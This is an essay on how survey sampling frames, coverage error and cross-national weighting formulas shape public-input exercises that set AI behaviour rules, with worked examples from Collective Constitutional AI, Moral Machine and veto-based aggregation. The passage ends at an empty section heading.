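# Sampling Frames and Weighting in Global Surveys About AI Behavior

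## How survey answers become rules for AI

Developers of AI systems decide how those systems behave by default, such as which requests a chatbot refuses, whether it takes a side in a political argument, and how much it tells a user about a set of medical symptoms. In recent years, some developers, academic groups and governments have put such questions to the public. Their surveys ask what an AI system should do, rather than whether people like or fear AI, and the answers sometimes change a product. Far fewer people answer these surveys than are affected by the results. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, surveyed about 1,000 Americans in 2023, and OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries in 2025. The results therefore depend heavily on who was surveyed and how their answers were combined.

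### From an answer to a model's behavior

The link between survey answers and an AI's rules is easiest to follow when the answers are turned into a written list of principles, as in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company and sent them to a modified version of Polis, a website where participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or off-topic entries, leaving 275 statements. They reworded some ("Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users") and dropped others, such as a wish that the AI report illegal activity, because a list of principles cannot give a model that ability. They then ranked the statements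 by a consensus score, merged the overlapping ones into a "constitution", and trained a model on it with Constitutional AI, a method for tuning a model to follow written principles.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a less direct approach, in which participants ranked four candidate replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices, rather than reviewing the rules themselves. OpenAI also had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, and people agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Researchers and, separately, a reasoning model turned the biggest disagreements into proposed edits. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and set aside the rest. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

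An edit to the Spec matters because OpenAI trains its models toward the document and evaluates them against it, as *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains. Employees write and approve the text, with public feedback as one input among several. OpenAI still revises the document, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganized it around five values.

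Preference data involve no written rule at all. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and related methods, people choose between model replies, and training makes the model likelier to produce replies of the kind they chose. If every comparison counts equally, a person who makes 40 comparisons counts twenty times as much as a person who makes two. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, correct for this by averaging within each rater first. Their weighted version of training minimizes

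L = (1/Z) × Σ wᵢLᵢ

where Lᵢ is the average penalty over all of rater i's comparisons (the penalty grows as the model favors the reply that the rater rejected), wᵢ is that rater's weight, and Z is the sum of the weights. They set wᵢ to the rater's chance of winning a seat in a lottery for a panel that roughly matches US adults on seven traits, so raters from groups that are scarce in the pool tend to get larger weights.

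*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) favors written principles over RLHF because the public can read and debate them, whereas RLHF relies on "opaque choices by crowdworkers". This matters for sampling because readers who find an odd clause in a constitution can ask who wanted it, but when a pool of raters is skewed, they have no written clause to question.

Survey answers can also be used to evaluate models. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) built a scorecard for each of 986 prompts from criteria that OpenAI's roughly 1,000 participants had written or rated. For a prompt from a manager who wants to avoid hiring women without getting sued, participants wanted the reply to warn of the legal penalties. In the fuller version of the scorecard, each criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion with sixteen raters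 counts twice as much as an equally well-rated one with a single rater. Developers can use the scores to compare models, though scoring a model doesn't change it. Hitzig and colleagues warn that other populations and other ways of aggregating would produce different scores.

Finally, the answers may go to regulators. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, note that US government documents on AI policy often cite survey results and that surveys have influenced AI policy in the UK. Awad, Anderson and colleagues, in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, propose showing people short scenarios in which values conflict and using machine learning to extract principles from their choices. These principles would both inform public policy and guide the behavior of autonomous systems.

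### Standing, measurement and aggregation

However survey answers become rules for AI, somebody has to make three decisions: whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute set out these decisions in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which criticizes proposals for AI that acts on the combined ethical views of society. He argues that society has no single combined view, because different choices about standing, measurement and aggregation produce different ones.

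Baum's running example is self-driving cars. A car that learns its driving style from its occupants gives no standing to the people who live with its pollution. Children and people not yet born are harder cases. Different ways of measuring one person's values can also give different results. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from her questionnaire answers will save energy. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future, in which the rates ranged from −6% to infinity, largely because the studies measured the same thing in different ways.

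He illustrates aggregation with a puzzle from the Marquis de Condorcet. One voter ranks three options A, B, C; another ranks them B, C, A; and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

If a designer also left these three decisions to the public, including who should count, someone would first have to decide whom to ask. Baum (2024) gives the example of women's suffrage, which men voted on in the United States and elsewhere because they already had the vote. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum calls leaving the decisions to the public circular, because the decisions determine society's aggregate values and so cannot be derived from those values.

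A survey team has to settle whom it will ask, and in what form, before the first answer comes in. It can choose its aggregation formula after seeing the answers without circular reasoning, because the choice is still the team's own. But choosing the formula early is better, because a team that has seen the answers can pick the formula whose result it likes. Baum's 2024 paper lists gerrymandering, along with loaded questions, among the ways to bias a system that aggregates people's views.

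The scoring formula can affect which statements enter an AI's constitution. Huang and colleagues sorted participants into two opinion groups according to their votes, then scored each statement by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other. Suppose one group is twice the size of the other. A statement that wins 98% of the larger group and 65% of the smaller has 87% support overall and a score of 0.64. A second statement that wins 86% of both groups has 86% support overall and a score of 0.74. The first would rank higher in a plain count, but only the second would have entered the constitution, because the study's cut-off was 0.723. They chose this cut-off to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, which was 95.

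*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which seems only partly right. With two groups, a score of 0.723 requires about 85% agreement in each, far more than a bare majority. But the formula protects a minority only if it shows up as a group in the votes. If 10% of each group objects to a statement, the statement still scores 0.81 and is included.

### Who drops out, and where

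Someone whose opinion is officially supposed to count may never be asked for it. Survey researchers have terms for the stages at which people are left out, and for the ways of choosing and reweighting those who remain. The examples in the table all concern a developer who wants to know whether adults in one country think a chatbot should refuse to diagnose illnesses.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
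|---|---|---|
| Target population | The people for whom the survey should speak | All adults in the country, whether or not they use chatbots |
| Sampling frame | The list, map or channel from which researchers actually draw respondents | The members of an online survey panel |
| Coverage error | Error that arises because some of the target population is not on the frame and differs from those who are | Villagers without internet access would welcome a diagnosis, and the panel has none of them |
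| Non-response bias | Error that arises because people who ignored the invitation differ from those who answered | Busy nurses skip the survey, and nurses favor refusal more than most |
| Probability sample | A sample in which everyone on the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection | A computer picks 2,000 of 20 million phone numbers at random, a chance of 1 in 10,000 each |
| Opt-in sample | A sample of people who chose to take part, so that their chances of inclusion are unknown | Users click a banner in the chatbot that invites them to help write its rules |
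| Quota sample | A sample that researchers fill until it matches the population on chosen traits | The survey turns away women under 30 once it has enough of them |
| Post-stratification | Reweighting answers so that groups count in proportion to their share of the population | Chatbot users make up 70% of the sample and 40% of adults, so each user's answer counts for less |

For the last row, suppose 80% of chatbot users and 50% of other people favor refusal. Chatbot users make up 70% of the raw sample, so the unweighted result is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71%. Weighting them to their correct share of 40% gives 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62%. Reweighting helps only to the extent that the non-users who answered think like the non-users who did not, and it cannot represent a group from which nobody answered.

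Quotas are similarly limited because they control only the traits they list. Sana and colleagues targeted US adults and matched their panel to the United States on age, religion and education, but not on nationality. Because they drew the panel from an international pool of raters, some of the people who filled American quotas lived in other countries. Loose use of the word "representative" hides such differences. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers with public surveys about AI and found that 14 claimed representative samples but did not use the term consistently.

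### The size of a coverage error

The damage from an incomplete frame follows from one line of algebra. Let m be the share of the target population that is missing from the frame, C the average answer among covered people and U the average among uncovered people. The true average is (1 − m)C + mU. Even a perfect survey of the frame finds C. Subtract the truth from the finding and what remains is

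coverage bias = m × (C − U)

or, in words, the share missing times the difference between covered and missing people. If 30% of people are off the frame, and support for a rule is 70% on the frame and 50% off it, the bias is 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. The survey reads 70% and the truth is 64%.

The formula does not include sample size, so a million respondents from the same frame would give the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error. Even a large gap in the frame causes no bias if the missing people happen to agree with everyone else, but U is usually unknown. In the example, support among people outside the frame could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 100%, which puts true support between 49% and 79%. The majority for the rule is fairly safe, because it would vanish only if fewer than about 3% of the missing people supported the rule, but the 70% figure is much less certain.

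Real exercises have had such gaps. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI, because a pilot without the screen had produced poor data. They noted that 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023 and assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much. By that figure, the screen could have excluded up to 42% of adults, although it asked a somewhat different question. If those people differed from the rest by 10 points on a statement, the error would be about 4 points, enough to matter for a statement near the cut-off. OpenAI's participants had to read English, which the company lists as a source of selection bias.

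There is some reason to expect that the people a survey covers differ greatly from those it misses. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, reports polls in which AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. The polls measured attitudes to AI, so they don't show what these groups think of any particular rule for its behavior, but they do show that it is risky to treat users as stand-ins for everybody.

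### Whether public opinion should count at all

One objection to turning survey answers into rules for AI is that majority approval doesn't make something ethical. Majorities have approved of terrible things, and a percentage doesn't include people's reasons. Baum cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the possibility that large parts of humanity may have "base or evil preferences", in which case an AI that follows the crowd will do worse than one that doesn't. Baum also argues that defending this approach by saying crowds produce better results is circular if the standard for "better" comes from the crowd. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, similarly argue that combining people's views still requires moral judgment and only moves it elsewhere, often out of sight.

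The usual reply is that a survey may inform a decision without settling it. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, a Behavioral Scientist article by researchers behind the Moral Machine, an online experiment on self-driving cars, treats crowdsourced opinion as another resource for policymakers. Even someone who thinks the public is wrong has a practical reason to find out what it thinks. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* points out that people can decline to use a machine whose ethics they reject, so even a morally excellent program does no good if nobody uses it.

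OpenAI's reviewers weighed the crowd's preferences against the company's safety policy and against risks that no participant could see from a single prompt, such as large-scale manipulation. The research group CSAIP takes the same approach to economic policy. Its *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) measures support for 79 proposals but does not endorse the most popular ones simply for being popular.

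A developer that makes the final decision can consult people only for show. Tahaei and colleagues place surveys on the fourth of eight rungs in the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. That rung is "consultation", which is legitimate but not enough by itself. Ignoring the public is not neutral, though. On Baum's account, a developer that writes the rules alone still decides who has standing, meaning whose views count, and gives it only to itself.

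I find the reply persuasive for safety decisions, where participants lack much of the relevant information, but less so for tone or political balance, where the developer doesn't obviously know better.

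## Weighting by person, by country or by respondent

Post-stratification corrects a sample within one country, usually using population shares from a census. A survey of several countries also needs weights to combine the national results. A census cannot determine these weights, because each country's share depends on what one considers a fair total.

Suppose a developer asks people in three countries whether a chatbot should refuse to write jokes about religion. Country A has 1.4 billion people and 500 respondents, 40% of whom favor refusal. Country B has 340 million people and 4,000 respondents, with 55% in favor. Country C has 10 million people and 500 respondents, with 90% in favor. Each national sample is random, so the only open question is how to combine the three results.

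### Four formulas and one example

Let pᵢ be the share in favor in country i, nᵢ the number of respondents there, Nᵢ the population, and K the number of countries. The combined result is then one of these:

- Respondent weighting: Σ(nᵢ × pᵢ) ÷ Σnᵢ
- Country weighting: Σpᵢ ÷ K
- Population weighting: Σ(Nᵢ × pᵢ) ÷ ΣNᵢ
- Square-root weighting: Σ(√Nᵢ × pᵢ) ÷ Σ√Nᵢ

Respondent weighting gives (500 × 40 + 4,000 × 55 + 500 × 90) ÷ 5,000 = 57%. Country weighting is the plain average of 40, 55 and 90, or 61.7%. Population weighting gives (1,400 × 40 + 340 × 55 + 10 × 90) ÷ 1,750 = 43.2%. Square-root weighting uses the square roots of the three populations in millions (37.4, 18.4 and 3.2) as weights and gives 47.4%. The same responses therefore show majority support for the rule under respondent and country weighting, but not under population or square-root weighting.

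| Rule | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Support | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent | 10% | 80% | 10% | 57.0% | 5,000 |
| Country | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 61.7% | 2,118 |
| Population | 80% | 19.4% | 0.6% | 43.2% | 775 |
| Square root | 63.4% | 31.2% | 5.4% | 47.4% | 1,199 |

Respondent weighting is the default when a team applies no weights. The team pools all the answers and averages them, so B, which supplied 80% of the respondents, gets 80% of the weight. That share reflects budgets and recruiting more than any view about fairness. With 4,000 interviews in A and 500 in B, the same national percentages would have produced an average of 46.5%. Large cross-national surveys such as the World Values Survey include weight variables with their data, so analysts have an alternative.

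### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make a sample less informative. If answers have variance σ², and w is each respondent's weight, the weighted average has variance σ² × Σw² ÷ (Σw)². A simple random sample of m people has variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives a formula that survey researchers credit to the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

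Under population weighting, each respondent represents 2.8 million people in A, 85,000 in B and 20,000 in C. In millions, the weights add up to 1,750. Their squares add up to 500 × 2.8² + 4,000 × 0.085² + 500 × 0.02² = 3,949, nearly all of it from A. The 5,000 answers therefore have an effective sample size of 1,750² ÷ 3,949, or about 775.

With population weighting, the 95% margin of error grows from about 1.4 points to 3.5, but support still falls short of half, at 39.7% to 46.7%. The square-root result is less certain because its range, about 44.5% to 50.2%, just includes a majority.

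How much extra interviews help depends on the country. Another 4,000 in B would raise the effective size from 775 to 778, while another 500 in A would roughly double it. A team that planned from the start to weight by population would do 4,000 interviews in A, 971 in B and 29 in C, and weighting would not reduce its effective size. But the estimate for C would then come from only 29 people, with a margin of error of about 11 points instead of under 3. Weighting by country calls for equal samples. A team that chooses its weighting rule after the fieldwork will probably have paid for interviews that add little to the effective size.

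Kish's formula assumes that answers vary about as much in one country as in another, and it measures only precision. Respondent weighting keeps the effective sample size at the full 5,000, but its estimate of what the 1,750 million people think is off by almost 14 points.

### Equal persons or equal countries

Population weighting follows from the idea that everyone an AI system affects should have an equal say in it. Baum calls this the procedural justification for consulting society, and quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". The same reasoning seems to count against country weighting, which gives each citizen of C as much weight as 140 citizens of A.

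A common complaint about population weighting is that the largest country outweighs the rest. If support in A fell below 37.5%, even unanimous support in B and C could not produce a majority. If everyone in C changed sides, the total would move by about half a point. Baum warns that a strict rule of one vote per individual can lead to a "tyranny of the majority". But people in A disagree with each other, and population weighting counts each of them. Some 560 million of them favor the rule, more than the whole population of B and C combined. A more practical worry is that errors in A's data also dominate the total. A 10-point coverage error in A shifts the total by 8 points, and A has only 500 respondents.

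Country weighting has precedents in the UN General Assembly and the US Senate. Baum traces the Senate's two seats per state to the Connecticut Compromise of 1787, which protected the interests of small states. A developer can't easily borrow that argument, because the small states were negotiating a union they could have refused to join, while C's 500 respondents haven't negotiated anything and don't hold office.

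Self-government is a better argument for weighting countries equally. A people that makes its own laws on speech, medicine and religion has some claim not to live under chatbot defaults chosen by a larger neighbor. That is a good reason to let defaults differ by country, but a weaker one for giving C a third of the say over a single default that also applies to people in A.

Country weighting protects small cultures inconsistently, although some people favor it for that purpose. C's 10 million people get a third of the total weight, while a religious minority of 10 million inside A gets 0.24%, less than the 0.57% it would get under population weighting. The rule protects groups that have their own state. Even C's protection is limited, because its responses are still averaged with those of A and B. If support were 20% in A and B and 90% in C, the country-weighted result would be only 43%.

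### Weighting by stake or use

People who use a chatbot every day arguably have a greater stake in its rules than people who have never used one. Suppose 20% of people in A use chatbots, 60% in B and 80% in C, and that support among users in each country matches support among all residents. Counting users instead of residents gives 47.0% support. If each user in B and C also has three times as many conversations as a user in A, counting conversations gives 51.3%, a majority again. A rule to weight by stake therefore has to specify how to measure stake.

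How much people use an AI is also a poor measure of how much it affects them. A joke about a religion can reach followers who don't have an account. And if each interaction counts, the most persistent users have the most influence. Baum gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. A "vocal minority" repeatedly engaged with it and taught it to speak vulgarities, which many other people did not want.

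A survey could instead ask people how strongly they feel. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong preference among 10% of humanity might counter a muddled one among 60%. Baum objects that this requires comparing how strongly different people hold their views, and that some people hold "protected" values that they refuse to trade off against anything. On a question about religious jokes, one group might hold that nobody may mock the sacred, while another holds that nobody may restrict speech. Both would report infinite strength. A survey team could cap the scale, but that distorts the views of people with such values.

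### Penrose's argument for the square root

Square-root weighting was designed to give every citizen of the world the same power, although it looks like a compromise between treating persons equally and treating countries equally. The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946 for the UN General Assembly, when he and many others hoped that the UN would grow into a federal world government (Machover, 2007, *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*).

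His argument concerns a vote in two stages. Citizens of each country vote yes or no, and their delegate then casts all of the country's votes for the winning side. A citizen's power is the chance that their own vote changes the final result, which is the product of two other chances:

power = (chance that the vote decides the country) × (chance that the country decides the assembly)

One citizen's vote decides their country's position only if the other votes tie. If N voters each toss a fair coin, the chance of a tie is about √(2 ÷ πN), or roughly 0.8 ÷ √N. The chance that a country decides the assembly's outcome is roughly proportional to its weight, provided that there are many countries and none dominates. A citizen's chance of deciding the outcome is therefore roughly proportional to the country's weight divided by √N, and weighting countries by √N makes it about equal for everyone. Country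 A has 140 times as many people as C, so a voter in A is about one-twelfth as likely to break a tie (√140 ≈ 11.8), and on this reasoning A should get about 12 times C's weight.

The argument does not apply to a survey that averages percentages. Country A's result enters the average as 40%, not as a single "no", so a person's answer counts even if it doesn't break a tie. Each person's influence is their country's weight divided by its population, which only population weighting makes equal across countries. With square-root weights, a citizen of C has about 12 times the influence of a citizen of A.

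Even if a team converted each country's responses into a single yes or no, it would still need many countries for square-root weighting, about 15 or more according to Machover. With only three, country A holds 63.4% of the square-root weight and wins every simple-majority vote, so B and C have no power.

The most doubtful assumption is that people vote by tossing coins. If 1,400 million people did, the expected gap between the two sides would be about 30,000 people. In the example, the gap in A is 280 million. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the assumption on actual elections. If it held, winning margins, as a share of the vote, would be proportional to the number of voters raised to the power −0.5. In US presidential results by state from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting power was −0.16. It was also closer to 0 than to −0.5 in both chambers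 of US state legislatures, both houses of Congress and national elections in Europe. Large electorates are therefore not much more likely than small ones to produce close results.

They then ran a simulation to find out why. They took the presidential vote in each congressional district, shifted every year's results to a national tie, and randomly grouped the districts into imaginary states. This removed the national, regional and state swings that move many voters at once. The power was −0.494, almost exactly what Penrose's argument requires. Penrose's mathematics was sound, but real voters influence one another and respond to the same events. Gelman and colleagues conclude that weights proportional to population are "basically fair". Their rough estimate for real elections implies weights proportional to population to the power 0.9, which would put support in the three-country example at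 43.7%, close to the population-weighted result.

Defenders of the square root know about this problem. Kirsch (2006), in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, asks which weights would give fair representation. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) concedes that if all the citizens of each state voted alike, each citizen's power would be inversely proportional to the state's population, which would lead back to weighting by population. It still assumes that voters are uncorrelated, as a reasonable ideal for a voting system meant for the future. That argument is somewhat persuasive for a constitution, which has to outlast current opinion. A survey team needs this assumption less, because it can check how closely people in the same country agreed in earlier surveys.

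Square-root weighting can also be used simply as a compromise, without Penrose's argument. In 2000, Sweden proposed roughly square-root weights for the EU's Council of Ministers as a convenient way to give large states more votes, though fewer than their populations would imply. The proposal got little support. Poland argued for the rule on Penrose's grounds in 2007 and, Machover reports, remained virtually isolated. Machover favors the rule but expects it would puzzle most people, which is a drawback for a developer who has to explain a result to the public.

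Square-root weighting also needs a reason for choosing the power 0.5. Country, square-root and population weighting weight each country by its population raised to the power 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. In the example, the majority disappears when the power passes about 0.35. Someone who cares about treating both people and countries equally could defend 0.3 as easily as 0.5, but 0.3 would keep the majority.

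Machover discusses another test of a two-stage system, the "majority deficit", which arises when the upper body takes a decision that most citizens oppose. Country weighting produces one in the example, because the rule passes with 756 million people for it and 994 million against. Weighting by the square root of population avoids a deficit here, but weighting by population to the power of 0.3 would not.

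### Why countries at all

Most of the disagreement in the example is within countries. Differences between national averages account for only about 2% of the variation in answers when countries are weighted by population, and 19% when they are weighted equally, even though national support ranges from 40% to 90%. Yes-or-no answers somewhat exaggerate the within-country share, because each person can only be at 0 or 100. Reporting a single view for country A would hide a split of 560 million people against 840 million.

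Changing borders can also change the result, even if no one's opinion changes. If A split into two countries of 700 million people, each with 40% support, the country-weighted total would drop from 61.7% to 56.3%. If C split instead, it would rise to 68.8%. Square-root weighting is less sensitive, though splitting A would still lower the total from 47.4% to 45.8%. The population-weighted total would stay the same. Baum relates this to what geographers call the "modifiable areal unit problem", in which different ways of drawing districts yield different totals from the same people. A survey team can't easily manipulate national borders, but that doesn't make them better suited to weighting.

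Language may be a more natural unit for surveys about chatbots, since people use a chatbot in a particular language and its behavior may differ between languages. Spanish is an official language in about twenty countries and Japanese in one, so weighting countries equally gives Spanish speakers about twenty times as much total weight as Japanese speakers. India gets the same weight as Japan, although its constitution lists 22 languages. Language is an imperfect unit too, because Spanish speakers in Madrid and La Paz may agree on little.

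The main reasons for using countries are practical. Governments count their populations, survey firms recruit nationally, and regulators have national powers. These are good reasons to collect and publish results by country, but they don't imply that results should be weighted by country. Another option is to group people by their answers, as Huang and colleagues did when they sorted participants by how they voted. This can identify minorities that don't correspond to national borders, although the result depends on the number of groups used.

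### A minority under averaged preferences

Some proposals for machine ethics average something more detailed than yes-or-no answers, which makes the effect on minorities less obvious. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a method that Noothigattu and colleagues proposed in 2018 for Moral Machine data. The method describes each possible outcome of a crash as a list of numbers, such as how many pedestrians and how many passengers die. Each person has a matching list of weights, which the method infers from their choices. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results gives the outcome a score, and the person prefers the outcome with the higher score. To decide for society, the method averages everyone's weights, and the car uses those averages to choose.

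Feffer and colleagues imagine a population of two groups, a majority and a minority, in which all members of a group have identical weights. A list of weights can be drawn as an arrow, and only its direction matters, because doubling every weight leaves all the choices the same. The wider the angle between the two groups' arrows, the more often they disagree. Among the cases where they disagree, the minority gets its way in this proportion:

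minority's share of disputes won = (angle between average and majority) ÷ (angle between minority and majority)

In the three-country example, B and C together make up a 20% minority. If the minority's arrow is at right angles to the majority's, the average points 14.0 degrees away from the majority, and the minority wins 14.0 ÷ 90 = 15.6% of disputes. At 60 degrees it wins 18%, at 150 degrees it wins only 6%, and if the groups are exact opposites it wins none. The minority always wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and it wins less as the disagreement grows. This is because an arrow that points sideways turns the average, while one that points backward mostly shortens it, and length doesn't affect any decision.

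The minority does even worse if people misstate their views to influence the result. A minority of 20% can turn the average by at most 14.5 degrees by exaggerating, and the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction to bring the average back to exactly where it wants it. In any stable outcome, where neither group could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups' views are nearly opposite, no stable outcome exists and each group always has a reason to revise its report. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the groups don't need to conspire, as long as individuals know the sizes of the groups and where the average points.

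These results may not fully apply to real surveys, because the model assumes two groups without internal disagreement and lets people report their weights directly. It also draws outcomes evenly from all directions, whereas actual dilemmas probably cluster around a few conflicts. The results on exaggeration assume that people know a good deal about everyone else, which most survey panel members don't. Such exaggeration is more likely on an open website that publishes running totals. The result for honest answers is more relevant to surveys because it doesn't require anyone to answer strategically.

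Proportionality is also a demanding standard. If the same population voted on each dispute separately, a united majority of 80% would win all of them, so averaging the weights gives the minority more than majority rule does. Feffer and colleagues find that taking the median of each weight, a common alternative, also lets the majority win every dispute.

Picking one person at random and following their preferences would give the minority its way 20% of the time on average, and nobody would have a reason to lie about their preferences. If each of the 1,750 million people were equally likely to be picked, the religious-jokes rule would have a 43.2% chance of being adopted. Economists have long objected that the method leaves too much to chance, and it is hard to imagine a developer defending a rule because one randomly chosen person in B supported it.

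### Vetoes in place of averages

A minority may care more about avoiding the few results it finds intolerable than about winning its share of disputes. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) start from this concern in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* They ask which options a society should consent to, and leave the choice among them for later. This suits AI rules fairly well, because a developer often needs to know which behaviors are unacceptable before it decides which is best.

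In their model each voter rates all the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. Let n be the number of voters. A group of s voters can block an option if two conditions hold:

1. Nobody in the group finds the option acceptable.
2. The share of all options that everyone in the group prefers to it is greater than 1 − s/n.

A fifth of the voters, voting together, can therefore block roughly the fifth of the options they like least, whatever the other voters do. This is proportional veto power, an idea that Dong and colleagues adapt from the economist Hervé Moulin. He showed that no rule can give groups more veto power than this without sometimes rejecting every option.

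Proportional vetoes alone can let through options that hardly anyone likes, because opponents may not share enough dislikes to block anything. The paper's preferred rule, the "approval-weighted veto core", divides the blocking group's size, s, by the number of voters who approve of the option instead of by the total number of voters, n. In the worst case for the blocking group, everyone else approves, and its veto power is s ÷ (n − s). A minority of 10% can then block about 11% of the options, and a minority of 40% can block 67%. The rule rejects any option that fewer than half of the voters approve of. Because it gives blocking groups more power, it may reject every option on the list.

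Dong and colleagues tried these rules on five datasets. In 50 of 319 cases from CoVal, a set of rankings of model replies by OpenAI's participants, a plain majority threshold accepted at least one reply that a group with proportional veto power could have blocked. It did the same in 37 of 60 cases built from a survey on who should receive donated kidneys. The approval-weighted rule never accepted an option that such a group could have blocked.

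The voters are individuals in this theory and in most of the tests. The researchers treated each country as one voter only for the Moral Machine, with weights fitted to the choices of all its respondents. They dropped countries with fewer than 1,000 complete responses or a poorly fitting model, which left 137. They then generated 100 random policies at a time and simulated which ones each country would approve. In these 60 cases, the plain majority threshold accepted no policy that a minority could have blocked.

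A simpler explanation for this result is that averaging within countries had already removed most of the disagreement, since a country's dissenters can't form a blocking group if the country has only one vote. In all 60 cases, at least one policy won the approval of all 137 countries. Unanimous approval was possible in barely half of the CoVal cases, where the voters were people. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that minorities have little to fear from majorities of countries.

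In the three-country example, the choice between weighting by country and by person affects both whether the ban on religious jokes passes and how much power C has to block policies. If each country counts as one voter that approves a rule when most of its people do, B and C approve the ban and A does not. Under the approval-weighted rule, A then has a veto power of 1 ÷ 2, so it can block the ban only if it prefers more than half of the other possible policies. C would have the same power if A and B outvoted it, despite having a population 140 times smaller. If each person counts as a voter instead, the ban fails because only 43.2% approve, and C's whole population could block just over half a percent of the options on its own.

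Dong and colleagues assume that voters answer truthfully, and they leave open how well their rules would work if people lied. They also take the list of options as given, though whoever writes the list has a good deal of influence. Suppose a fifth of the voters find 15 of 100 options intolerable. Proportional veto power lets them block all 15. If the list's writer adds 15 near-copies of those options, the same voters can block only about 22 of the 30.

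## Open websites and the Moral Machine experiment

Fair weights for countries do little good if the respondents in each country don't represent its population. This is likely with open websites, because they collect opt-in samples. A small team can reach more countries with a website than it could afford to survey, but it can't control who responds. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and someone has to die.

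*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The site opened in English in June 2016, and the team added nine languages between November 2016 and March 2017. The study uses data up to December 2017.

### A choice between two crashes

Each dilemma consists of two pictures. In one, the car stays on course and kills a group of one to five characters. In the other, it swerves and kills a different group. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer, but they cannot answer that the car should ignore who the victims are.

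A session has 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other 12 test six factors, with two dilemmas for each: species (people or pets), number of characters, age, gender, fitness and social status. Every dilemma also varies three more factors at random: whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether a group is in the car or on the crossing, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. With 20 kinds of character, the nine factors allow about 26 million different dilemmas. The team wanted so many answers mainly for this reason. They write that testing nine factors on representative samples in hundreds of countries would "verge into the impossible".

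For each factor, the team compared how often visitors spared characters with one trait and characters with the opposite trait, averaging over everything else in the scene. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing the old. Since one group survives and the other dies, the two probabilities add up to 1, so visitors spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time (0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49).

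The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preferences for people who cross legally and people of higher status came next. Preferences for the fit, for women, and for pedestrians over passengers were weaker. The weakest preference, for letting the car stay on course, had an effect of 0.06, which is a split of 53 to 47.

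The computer assigned the factors at random, so these comparisons are valid for the people who took part, but random assignment doesn't justify generalizing from the site's visitors to everyone else.

### Who visited the site

Most Moral Machine users were men (70%), most had been to college, and most were in their 20s and 30s, according to the supplement to Awad and colleagues' paper. These figures come from an optional survey that the team added four months after the launch.

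The documents give different counts of how many people filled in the demographic survey. The paper reports 492,921 people. The *Reporting Summary* (Rahwan, 2018), which accompanies the article, reports demographic information for 586,000 users aged 15 to 75, of whom 27% were women and 2% "others". Neither document explains the difference of about 93,000. The larger count may include everyone who used the survey pages, and the smaller one only those who answered all the demographic questions. Two years later, the team published a figure close to the larger count: 585,531 users had moved at least one of the sliders that came with the survey. On either count, the researchers know little beyond location about three-quarters or more of the 2.3 million users. The usual description of Moral Machine users therefore covers only the minority who also volunteered information about themselves.

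The main analysis also gives more weight to people who played more, because it pools all decisions. A session has 13 decisions, but the average user made about 17. When the team reran the analysis on only each user's first completed session, the effects kept their direction and roughly their size.

Awad and colleagues suggest that the skewed sample is less of a problem if the target population is narrower. Their users may resemble technically minded people who take an interest in self-driving cars and will probably buy them first, though the team admits that this is hard to verify. The narrower population also leaves out most of the people whom such a car might hit. Narrowing it to fit the sample after the data are in changes whose views count.

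### Reweighting the American respondents

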